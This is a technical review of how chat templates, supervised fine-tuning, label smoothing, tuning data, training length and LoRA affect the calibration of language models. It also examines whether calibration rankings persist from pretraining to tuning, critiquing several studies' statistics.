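A chat template also marks who gave an answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this changes the model's confidence in it. They showed each tuned model a question with one of the four options as its answer, placed either in the model's own turn, as if the model had already given it, or in the user's message. They then measured the model's confidence in the answer with P(True) and by asking for a percentage or a phrase. They did this for all four options, so both versions covered the same answers.

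All six models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn than when it was in the user's, whichever method the researchers used. The average difference on MMLU was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases, and ECE was higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidences would sum to 100%. Depending on the method, the tested models' confidences summed to between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's turn, and to between 198% and 315% when they were in the model's.

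Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". The models were less confident in the user's answers, whereas they would have been more confident in them if they mainly tended to agree with users. The proposed explanation is that a model normally gives an answer only if it assigns it a high probability, so an answer's appearance in the model's own turn counts as evidence that it is right. At least three of the four options were not the model's first choice, so the effect must come from the answer's position in the conversation. The wording may contribute a little, since the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

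The effect also appeared on school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options, and in GPT-5.2. It was close to zero for some combinations of model and task, such as the two larger Qwen and Gemma models on school mathematics. The effect suggests an easy way to improve the measurement without changing the model, which is to move the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident it is.

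It's less clear that ownership explains the extra 0.03 from the chat template. That experiment measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter, before the conversation contained an answer. When the researchers used P(True) instead, the template lowered ECE for three of the six models.

### What SFT does on its own

Released pairs like these can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because most released models have also gone through later training stages. Isolating it requires either checkpoints saved between stages, as in the Tülu 3 family, or new training runs that stop after SFT.

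In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) ran SFT on three pretrained models, using three public instruction datasets: Alpaca, OpenHermes and a mixture from the Tülu 3 project. After SFT on the Tülu 3 data, ECE on MMLU was 0.050 for Llama 3 8B, 0.096 for Mistral 7B and 0.341 for Gemma 2 2B. The main results don't include the pretrained models, so these figures don't show how much of the error came from SFT.

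*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides the missing starting points. It uses two benchmarks made of translated exams. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages with up to ten.

| Pretrained model | Benchmark | Before SFT | After SFT on OpenHermes | After SFT on Tülu 3 |
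|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

SFT alone can damage calibration. ECE rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, by an average of 0.09 on GlobalMMLU and 0.03 on MMLU-ProX. The models and benchmarks differ from those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, so comparing 0.09 with their 0.13 wouldn't show how much of the total is due to SFT.

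How much fine-tuning worsened calibration depended heavily on the pretrained model. On GlobalMMLU, the same Tülu 3 data added 0.025 to Mistral's calibration error and 0.134 to Gemma's. The difference was larger with OpenHermes, which added 0.012 to Mistral's error and 0.266 to Gemma's.

Mistral's calibration improved on MMLU-ProX because it answered more questions correctly. SFT on Tülu 3 raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 31.2%. If Mistral was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence also rose, but by less, from about 39% to about 44%. In some languages, accuracy didn't improve. In Yoruba, for example, which the tuning data doesn't contain, the models' accuracy stayed the same while their confidence rose.

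### The explanation from distribution shift

Huang and colleagues explain the damage by the difference between the tuning examples and the exam questions. They rely on a theorem that Oh and colleagues proved in 2024 for models that combine images and text. The theorem gives an upper limit on a model's calibration error on unfamiliar data, which is the sum of four terms:

- the model's error on its training data;
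- *d*/σ, where *d* is the number of features the model uses to represent an input and σ measures how independent those features are;
- a term for how well any single model could do on the familiar and unfamiliar data together;
- a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

If two features nearly duplicate each other, σ is close to zero and the limit becomes very large. Fine-tuning should therefore weaken the guarantee by making features more alike.

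A model could have a very high upper limit on its calibration error and still be well calibrated. The theorem also assumes that each feature has the same distribution in the familiar and unfamiliar data, and that every pair of features follows a bell-shaped distribution, which may not hold for a language model. To explain why Gemma 2 2B lost so much more calibration than Mistral 7B on the same data, one would have to show that its features became more alike during SFT.

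There is simpler evidence that distribution shift matters. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, SFT on the tested tasks improved calibration, while in other experiments SFT on general instructions usually made calibration worse on exams. These experiments also used different starting models and differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing spreads a small share β of the target probability evenly over the whole vocabulary of *V* tokens. The target for the reference token becomes

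$$1 - \beta + \frac{\beta}{V}$$

and the target for each other token becomes β/*V*. Huang and colleagues use β = 0.1. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the reference token's target is 0.9 and every other token's target is a little under one in a million.

Smoothing limits overconfidence by discouraging large gaps between logits, the scores that a network converts into token probabilities. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite gap between the reference token's logit and the others. In ordinary SFT, each increase in that gap lowers the loss on the training example. With smoothing, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.9*V*/0.1), about 14 for this vocabulary, and rises if the gap grows beyond that. Huang and colleagues prove that the added term works approximately like a penalty on the average distance between the highest logit and the rest.

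The smoothed loss is no longer a proper loss, because it is lowest when the model assigns a probability of only about 0.9 to a token that is certain. This biases the model towards low confidence, which helps when SFT would otherwise make it overconfident.

On MMLU it helped every time. Each cell of this table gives the ECE after ordinary SFT, then after SFT with smoothing:

| Pretrained model | Alpaca | Tülu 3 | OpenHermes |
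|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.096, 0.028 | 0.071, 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113, 0.073 | 0.050, 0.012 | 0.038, 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343, 0.125 | 0.341, 0.020 | 0.353, 0.016 |

Accuracy hardly changed. For Gemma 2 2B on Tülu 3, it went from 53.3% to 53.1%, while ECE fell by more than 90%. ECE also fell in every comparison on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and ARC-Easy (school science). Two models have identical HellaSwag figures after tuning on Alpaca, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

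In the multilingual runs, smoothing brought ECE on GlobalMMLU close to its level before SFT. Gemma 2 2B ended slightly below that level, at about 0.044, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed above it, at 0.032 and 0.038 compared with 0.023. On MMLU-ProX, Gemma's smoothed models had errors of 0.059 and 0.087, compared with 0.040 for the pretrained model. Smoothing can therefore undo most of the damage, but it doesn't reliably restore the original calibration. These scores measure only the size of the error, so they don't show whether smoothing preserves the ordering.

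Smoothing did little for some small models. Among Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, it helped the smaller models less. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the length *D* of the internal vector that the last layer turns into one logit per token. The largest possible gap between logits grows with √*D*. If *D* is small and the vocabulary is large, they argue, the model can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct.

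Gemma 2 2B is hard to reconcile with this argument. It has a small *D* and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it was by far the most overconfident of the three models after ordinary SFT, and smoothing helped it most. Huang and colleagues argue that its softcapping, which keeps logits within a fixed range, allows small models to become overconfident. But a cap on logits also limits the gaps between them, which should make extreme confidence harder to reach. The cause of the failure in small Llama models is still unknown.

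Memory is a more practical obstacle. The usual memory-efficient programs for computing the loss avoid storing a logit for every vocabulary token at every position, but many of them don't support smoothing. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2's vocabulary, a standard implementation with smoothing needed 28 gigabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote a faster version that needs about 1.2 gigabytes, so memory need not rule out smoothing.

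### Cases where tuned models are better calibrated

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, compared 41 models on a different kind of task. Intent classification means sorting a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" into one of a fixed list of categories. The study includes eight pairs of pretrained and released instruction-tuned models. Five of the tuned models had a higher ECE than their pretrained versions, but three had a lower one:

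| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.2% | 65.0% | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 62.4% | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 64.2% | 0.396 | 0.329 |

The average ECE of the eight pairs was 0.21 both before and after tuning. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not generally worsen calibration.

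Llama 3.1 8B was also tested in the MMLU comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, where tuning raised its ECE from 0.066 to 0.118 even without a chat template. The same pair of models gave opposite results in the two comparisons, so the difference must come from the task or the measurement.

On MMLU, confidence is the probability of a single letter. Ganesh and colleagues had each model write the category as free text and used the probability of the whole text as its confidence. A pretrained model may split its probability among "alarm set", "set alarm" and "alarm_set", even if it gives almost no probability to any other category. Longer labels also get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below 1.

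The pretrained Llama was often underconfident. It was right 68.8% of the time, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.312, but its actual ECE was 0.396. At least some of that error must come from underconfident answers, and probably most of it does. If tuning teaches the model to write labels in the expected form, its confidence rises towards its accuracy and ECE falls. The same rise would worsen calibration on MMLU, where the pretrained model's confidence was already about right.

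Underconfidence would also mean that lower accuracy improves ECE. Qwen2.5 7B lost 7 percentage points of accuracy while its ECE fell by 0.107. If it was underconfident before tuning, up to two thirds of that improvement could come from the drop in accuracy. Its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.153 to 0.160.

The study used only the first 500 requests from a single dataset for its calibration results, and Ganesh and colleagues describe their confidence measure as approximate. It is good evidence that tuning need not raise ECE, but weaker evidence that tuning leaves confidence unchanged. We can learn little from it about SFT in particular, since these are again released models.

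### Tuning data

Of the three tuning sets that Huang and colleagues used, Alpaca produced the worst calibration and OpenHermes the best for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama's ECE on MMLU was 0.113 after tuning on Alpaca and 0.038 after tuning on OpenHermes. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that full fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most harm to calibration. They tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model, on equally large samples of Alpaca and of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and measured calibration on MMLU, on predicting the next token of ordinary text, and on predicting the names of people and things in Wikipedia articles.

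Zhu and colleagues blamed synthetic data. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 175 human-written tasks, and the responses were more alike than those in OpenAssistant. The later results make synthetic origin an unlikely cause, because OpenHermes is also synthetic, but the similarity of the responses is still a plausible one. Testing this would require tuning sets that differ in variety but match in length, subject and source, and the sets in these two studies differ in all four.

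The ranking of tuning sets doesn't hold for every model either. On MMLU, Gemma 2 2B ended up with an ECE of about 0.35 whichever set it was tuned on, and on GlobalMMLU its calibration was much worse with OpenHermes than with Tülu 3. A developer can't simply pick the dataset that worked best for another model.

### Length of training

Zhu and colleagues trained models for three passes over the tuning data and found that more passes generally made calibration worse. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant improved calibration relative to the pretrained LLaMA, perhaps because the model had become better at following the instructions, but later passes quickly raised the calibration error. This fits the explanation that overconfidence comes from memorising a small dataset.

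*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also found that confidence kept rising during training, in both right and wrong predictions. The same happened across all six factors the researchers varied, including the number of training steps, the amount of data and the number of adjustable parameters. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that extra passes over the training data have less regular effects when models write longer answers.

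These results favour short training, but they don't show how many passes would suit other models. Huang and colleagues tried four learning rates, which set how far each step changes the weights, and kept the best one for each model. One pass at a high rate can change a model more than several passes at a low one, so a recommended number of passes is of little use without the learning rate.

### Keeping more of the pretrained model

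Changing less of the model can also limit the damage to calibration. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, models tuned with LoRA were better calibrated than fully tuned ones on all three tasks, and additional passes over the training data often changed their calibration error by only about 0.001.

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested the same idea more broadly, but on RoBERTa, an older kind of model from 2019 that learns to fill in missing words. They added a classifier to it for each task. For one task, they tuned the model to recognise whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, then tested it on pairs of Twitter messages. Ordinary tuning gave an ECE of 0.024 on the Quora questions and 0.101 on the Twitter messages. The tuned model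 was even more confident on unrelated Wikipedia text, where the task makes no sense, and its confidence there was close to 100% after three passes through the training data.

LoRA's results were mixed. It lowered ECE to 0.011 on the Quora questions but only to 0.086 on the Twitter messages. On SWAG, a test of everyday reasoning, it raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.051 on familiar questions but lowered it from 0.088 to 0.044 on unfamiliar ones from HellaSwag. It also lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on the familiar data of all three tasks. Part of LoRA's calibration benefit may therefore come from learning less of the new task, which is a poor trade-off if the developer needs the accuracy.

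He et al. got better results by continuing the pretraining task during tuning. The model kept filling in missing words in Wikipedia text while it learned to classify, and the researchers penalised it for moving away from the pretrained model's predictions. On the Twitter messages, this cut ECE from 0.101 to 0.013 with no loss of accuracy. For a current language model, the nearest equivalent would mix ordinary text into the SFT data and keep the model's predictions on that text close to those it made before tuning. The RoBERTa results make that worth trying, though they come from a much smaller model with a different training task and a separate classifier.

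Zhu and colleagues also reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback after SFT did not harm calibration further. The Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested are evidence against a general rule that stages after SFT do no further harm. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for their reinforcement learning, which may have limited how much it changed the model.

### Which choices have controlled evidence

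Label smoothing has the strongest support. Two studies, one by Huang and colleagues and one by a team with overlapping members, compared it with ordinary SFT on a total of 15 combinations of model, tuning set and study. Average error was lower with label smoothing in all 15. The evidence for limiting the number of passes over the tuning data is also controlled, because researchers measured the same run at successive points, but the detailed results for instruction tuning come from one early model.

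Changing the tuning set can affect calibration as much as smoothing does, but the experiments don't show which property of the data matters. Controlled comparisons favour LoRA on LLaMA 7B but are mixed on RoBERTa. The evidence for continuing pretraining during tuning is good only on RoBERTa. For a developer who can do only one extra run, the sensible experiment is to repeat SFT with smoothing and compare the two models' calibration on questions like those users will ask.

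## Does the better-calibrated pretrained model become the better-calibrated tuned model?

Even if supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises calibration error, a developer can use calibration measured before SFT to choose between pretraining mixtures, as long as the best-calibrated model is still the best afterwards. Testing this requires models that differ in their pretraining data but go through the same SFT. Fan and colleagues trained such models and found that the models often keep their ranking by confidence. But the study didn't measure calibration error, and the ranking by error can change even when the ranking by confidence doesn't.

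### The experiment

Fan and colleagues pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures. Each mixture combines web text, code and curated reference material such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. The web text comes from one of three collections: RefinedWeb, which has little quality filtering; FineWeb-Edu, which keeps educational pages; or DCLM, whose creators used a model to score pages for quality. Each collection appears in three proportions:

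| Mixture | Web text | Code | Curated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Balanced | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Code-heavy | 25% | 45% | 30% |

This gives nine mixtures and 18 pretrained models. The share of curated material rises along with the share of code, and the RefinedWeb mixtures use a different code collection from the other six, so it's hard to say which ingredient caused a difference. Rankings can still be compared.

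Every model then went through SFT on Tulu-v2-mix, a public collection of about 326,000 instruction examples. There was no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, so any change comes from SFT. According to the training settings, the small models made five passes over this data and the large ones ten. The amount of pretraining is less clear, because the main text gives 12 billion tokens for the small models and 52 billion for the large ones, but the settings imply about 210 billion for both.

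The researchers tested every model on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after SFT. Seven cover commonsense reasoning, four cover science, four cover natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), and five cover semantic understanding, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The model's answer is the option with the highest probability. For each benchmark, they recorded accuracy and mean confidence, which is the average probability of the chosen option, right or wrong.

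Fan and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the options' probabilities to add up to 1. Without rescaling, mean confidence would depend partly on the length of the options, and comparing it with accuracy would make little sense.

### Two correlations

The cross-stage correlation compares the nine mixtures on one benchmark. If $c_i^{\text{PT}}$ is the mean confidence of the model pretrained on mixture *i* before SFT, and $c_i^{\text{SFT}}$ is its mean confidence afterwards, then

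$$r_{\text{conf}}^{\text{stage}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(c_i^{\text{PT}}-\bar c^{\,\text{PT}}\right)\left(c_i^{\text{SFT}}-\bar c^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(c_i^{\text{PT}}-\bar c^{\,\text{PT}}\right)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(c_i^{\text{SFT}}-\bar c^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over the mixtures. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. Replacing the confidences with accuracies gives the cross-stage correlation for accuracy.

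The accuracy-confidence correlation compares benchmarks for one model at one stage of training. If the model has accuracy $a_b$ and mean confidence $c_b$ on benchmark *b*, then

$$r_{\text{align}} = \frac{\sum_{b}\left(a_b-\bar a\right)\left(c_b-\bar c\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{b}\left(a_b-\bar a\right)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{b}\left(c_b-\bar c\right)^2}}$$

Fan and colleagues call this "performance-confidence alignment" and use it as a proxy for calibration. They mostly calculate it within a category of benchmarks, so each value depends on only four to seven points.

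### The pooled results

Averaged over all 20 benchmarks, the cross-stage correlations were:

| Model size | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 240 million | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 1 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 |

These figures come from the paper's table of individual benchmarks. Its main text gives 0.51 and 0.60 for accuracy and 0.68 and 0.39 for confidence, which are averages that exclude the MultiRC benchmark. The correlation for confidence was positive on all 20 benchmarks for the small models and on 19 for the large ones, though its size varied greatly by task.

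A correlation is easier to interpret as a choice between two models. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that two randomly chosen models keep their order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Someone who used pretraining to guess which of two models would be more confident after SFT would be right 73% of the time if the correlation were 0.66 and 63% of the time if it were 0.41, compared with 50% by chance.

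Fan and colleagues also asked whether the correlations between benchmarks persist after SFT. Two benchmarks have a high correlation if the mixtures that raise confidence on one also raise it on the other. The researchers calculated this correlation for every pair of benchmarks before and after SFT, then compared the two sets of results. For the 240-million-parameter models, the two sets had a correlation of 0.73, which the researchers describe as "a stronger form of persistence".

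This result doesn't show whether individual models keep their rank. If SFT reversed the confidence ranking of the nine mixtures on every benchmark, two benchmarks that were correlated before SFT would still be correlated afterward, because both rankings had flipped. The similarity between the two sets of correlations could then be 1 while every cross-stage correlation was −1.

The reported p-value, below 10⁻³², is also misleading. It matches a test that treats all 190 pairs of benchmarks as independent observations. But every pair comes from the same nine models, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 190 independent observations would.

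### Keeping the ranking by confidence but not by error

Among underconfident models with equal accuracy, the most confident has the smallest calibration error. SFT can make all of them overconfident without changing their ranking by confidence, and if their accuracies are still equal, the least confident then has the smallest error.

The ranking by calibration error can even reverse while the rankings by confidence and accuracy both persist. In this invented example, the gap is confidence minus accuracy:

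| Mixture | Confidence before | Accuracy before | Gap before | Confidence after | Accuracy after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

The correlation between values before and after SFT is 1 for both confidence and accuracy, but −1 for the gap between them. Mixture A is the best calibrated before SFT and the worst afterwards. SFT raised confidence equally for all three models, but it raised accuracy most for C, so C's overconfidence grew least.

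Fan and colleagues show that a model's confidence after SFT is partly predictable from its confidence before it. This doesn't support their conclusion that, for commonsense and science questions, choosing a pretrained model by its confidence is "a valid proxy for post-SFT calibration quality". Calibration also depends on accuracy, so predicting confidence would be enough to predict calibration only if accuracy changed in a suitable way too.

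If the options' probabilities add up to 1, the researchers already have the measurements for a better test. For each mixture and benchmark, they could subtract accuracy from mean confidence before and after SFT, then check whether the mixtures with the smallest absolute gaps before SFT also had the smallest gaps afterward. The absolute gap can understate expected calibration error (ECE), but it would measure calibration much more directly than confidence alone. The paper reports correlations between confidences but not the confidences themselves, so readers can't do the calculation.

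### Accuracy and confidence across benchmarks

The accuracy-confidence correlation ignores the gap between accuracy and confidence, which calibration depends on. Suppose a model has accuracies of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three benchmarks, with mean confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The correlation is 1, yet the model is overconfident by 0.3 on every benchmark. Another model has accuracies of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70, with mean confidences of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. Its confidence is always within 0.01 of its accuracy, but the correlation is −0.5.

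A low correlation may therefore mean only that a model performs about equally well on all the benchmarks. Small differences then determine the result, and these can easily be due to chance.

The correlation is calculated from averages for whole benchmarks, so it also can't show whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Fan and colleagues, though, interpret negative values as a sign that models are more confident when they are wrong. Suppose a model gets 80% of one benchmark right, with confidence 0.7 in its right answers and 0.4 in its wrong ones. On a second benchmark it gets 60% right, with confidence 0.9 in its right answers and 0.6 in its wrong ones. Its mean confidence is 0.64 on the first and 0.78 on the second. The correlation is −1 because the model is more confident on the benchmark where it is less accurate, even though on both benchmarks it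 is much more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Fan and colleagues did test whether this measure persists. For each category of benchmarks, they calculated the accuracy-confidence correlation for each of the nine mixtures before and after SFT, then correlated the two sets of values. The correlation between the two sets averaged 0.36 across the four categories for the small models and 0.18 for the large ones, and in one category the ranking tended to reverse. So mixtures with a relatively high accuracy-confidence correlation before SFT tended only weakly to have a relatively high one afterward. Even a strong tendency wouldn't have shown that their calibration errors kept the same ranking.

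The paper also advises developers who want well-calibrated models to prioritise pretraining data over corrections applied after training. The experiments didn't include these corrections, so they can't show that choosing better data is more effective. A correction could also fix a problem that wouldn't show up in correlations, such as every model being overconfident by the same amount.

### How much nine mixtures can settle

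With only nine mixtures, even a high correlation is uncertain. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into a quantity whose sampling error is close to normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The accuracy-confidence correlation persisted most strongly for small models on commonsense questions, with a correlation of 0.73 across the nine mixtures. The Fisher-transformed value is 0.929, with a standard error of 1/√6, or 0.408. Converted back to correlations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.94, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect.

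By the same calculation, a correlation over nine mixtures has to exceed about 0.66 for its 95% interval to exclude zero. The cross-stage correlation of confidence passes that threshold on 13 of the 20 benchmarks for the small models, but on only three for the large models. Nine mixtures are too few to detect a moderate relationship reliably, so confidence may also persist on the other benchmarks.

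Averaging over 20 benchmarks reduces the uncertainty, but by much less than 20 independent experiments would. The same nine models produced every result, and a model that is unusually confident on one benchmark is often unusually confident on similar ones. Among the small models, confidences on different science benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.85.

There may be even fewer than nine independent mixtures. The Fisher interval assumes the mixtures are independent draws from a larger population, but these fall into three groups, and the mixtures within each group share a web collection. If the choice of web collection accounts for most of the differences in confidence, the experiment is closer to a comparison of three data sources than of nine.

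The correlation also depends on how different the mixtures are. Suppose SFT adds a random change to each model's mean confidence, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the pretrained models' mean confidences have a standard deviation of 0.04, the expected correlation between confidence before and after SFT is about 0.89. If the models are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the correlation falls to about 0.45, even though SFT is no less predictable. Fan and colleagues varied the share of web text from 25% to 65%. The ranking is likely to be less stable for a developer choosing between mixtures that differ by a few percentage points.

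Fan and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds. The seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples, so two runs with the same data and settings can produce somewhat different models. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the difference between two mixtures comes from the seed rather than the data. Seed noise in SFT would usually lower the cross-stage correlation, but noise in pretraining could raise or lower it, because the tuned model inherits the random effects of its pretraining run.

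*Confident in a Confidence Score* repeated SFT with three seeds for each of six models on three tasks, which gives some idea of how much runs can differ. It measured how well confidence ordered the outputs by quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B on translation, SFT raised the score for average token probability by a mean of 0.092, but the standard deviation between seeds was 0.107. Across all 18 model-task combinations, that standard deviation ranged from 0.006 to 0.125. These results concern ordering within a model, so they don't show how much mean confidence or calibration error would vary.

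The same paper makes the stronger claim that nobody can predict from the pretrained model whether SFT will make a confidence score better or worse. Its evidence is that the scores got worse in 112 comparisons and better in 104. But more than half of the 12 scores, including entropy, are higher when the model is less confident, and the count doesn't reverse their sign. An improvement in one of those scores therefore counts as a deterioration, which makes a nearly even split likely whatever SFT does. For average token probability alone, the ordering improved in 13 of 18 cases. The paper also didn't try to predict the direction of the change from the pretrained models' properties.

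A larger experiment is feasible. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model with different pretraining data and objectives. They used measurements from pretraining to predict which of two variants would perform better after SFT, and their new measures cut the rate of wrong predictions by more than half. Researchers could use the same design to study calibration error instead of performance. With 50 independent variants, a correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.84.

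### Ranking models by calibration error itself

Published ECE values for released models provide a small but direct test. Across the six pairs of pretrained and tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured on MMLU, the correlation between ECE before and after tuning is 0.18 when the tuned models get plain prompts and 0.21 when they get the chat template.

With only six pairs, the 95% interval for each correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with a strong positive or negative relationship. Leaving out one pair at a time gives plain-prompt correlations from 0.02 to 0.31.

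Noise in the pretrained scores could also make the correlation low here, even if calibration rankings do persist. Five of the six pretrained models had an ECE between 0.040 and 0.066, and the test was probably small, so some of the ranking before tuning may be noise. If half of the variation in the pretrained scores came from noise, even a perfect underlying correlation would appear as about 0.71. A developer whose candidates are this close would need a much larger test to choose between them on ECE.

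Noise explains the P(True) results less well, because the pretrained models' errors ranged more widely on this measure, from 0.021 to 0.191. The correlation between errors before and after tuning was −0.18 with plain prompts and −0.43 with the chat template. Gemma 3 4B had the lowest error of the six models before tuning and by far the highest afterwards, at 0.578 with plain prompts. With only six pairs, one such model can determine the sign of the correlation.

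The comparison by Ganesh and colleagues looks much more favourable. Across their eight pairs on intent classification, the correlation between ECE before and after tuning is 0.73, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.95. But the correlation depends on two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which had by far the highest ECE both before and after tuning. Without them, the correlation among the other six is −0.27. The rank correlation over all eight pairs, which doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, is only 0.38.

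In that study, a developer could have used the pretrained scores to avoid the two worst models, but not to choose among the rest. A low ECE would also have been a poor guide on its own. Pythia 1.4B had the lowest ECE of the pretrained models, at 0.032, because its confidence was low and it sorted only 3% of the requests correctly.

Both sets of released models also differ from those in the experiment by Fan and colleagues because each developer used its own tuning process. A model may therefore fall in the ranking because of its pretraining or because its developer tuned it differently. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that option probabilities were well calibrated for most models on one question set, but "actively anti-calibrated" for the instruction-tuned versions of every Llama 2 and Mistral model tested. This clustering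 by developer suggests that the tuning processes may be responsible.

Combining several model families can also hide a relationship within each family. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the loss of nine pretrained Qwen and Llama models with their scores on four tasks. Within each family, a lower loss went with a higher score on every task, but the correlation over all nine models was only −0.35. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured six pairs, two from each of three families, which is too few to check for this. With plain prompts, the better-calibrated Llama and Qwen models were still better calibrated after tuning, while the order of the two Gemma models reversed. The two Qwen models differed by only 0.003 before tuning, so their initial order means little.

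## Why does persistence differ between kinds of task?

Averaging over 20 benchmarks hides large differences between tasks. In the smaller models, the ranking by confidence on commonsense questions is almost unchanged after SFT, while the ranking on inference questions is nearly lost.

Natural language inference means deciding whether one statement follows from another. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the statement "Someone is making music" follows, "The stage is empty" is a contradiction, and "The concert is sold out" could be true or false. Some benchmarks have a label for each of these three cases, and others have only two labels, for whether or not the second statement follows.

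### Results by category

Fan and colleagues found these average correlations between confidence before and after SFT, over models pretrained on nine data mixtures:

| Category | Benchmarks | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 7 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Science | 4 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Semantic understanding | 5 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Natural language inference | 4 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

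If scores are normally distributed, a developer using pretraining to guess which of two small models would be more confident after SFT would be right about 84% of the time on commonsense questions and 57% of the time on inference.

The individual benchmarks show how far each category holds together:

| Benchmark | Task | Test questions | 240 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a passage | 10,042 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
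| PIQA | Reason about everyday objects and actions | 1,838 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| SIQA | Reason about social situations | 1,954 | 0.93 | −0.35 |
| MNLI | Inference with three labels | 9,815 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| CB | Inference with three labels | 56 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA have similarly high correlations in the small models, but only HellaSwag's stays high in the large ones, so we can't assume that confidence persists on commonsense tasks in general. Inference tasks are more consistent, with a low average correlation at both sizes. Most of the small models' average of 0.21 comes from one benchmark, QNLI, at 0.55, while the other three are at 0.16 or below.

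For the small models, the 95% interval is 0.70 to 0.99 on HellaSwag and −0.66 to 0.67 on CB. The intervals don't quite overlap, so the difference between these extremes is probably real, but smaller differences between benchmarks mean little.

CB also has only 56 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The small number of questions can't fully explain CB's low confidence correlation, though. A small test should add more noise to accuracy than to mean confidence, because each answer counts as either right or wrong, yet the small models' accuracy on CB has a cross-stage correlation of 0.73. MNLI has nearly 10,000 questions, and its confidence correlation is almost as low as CB's.

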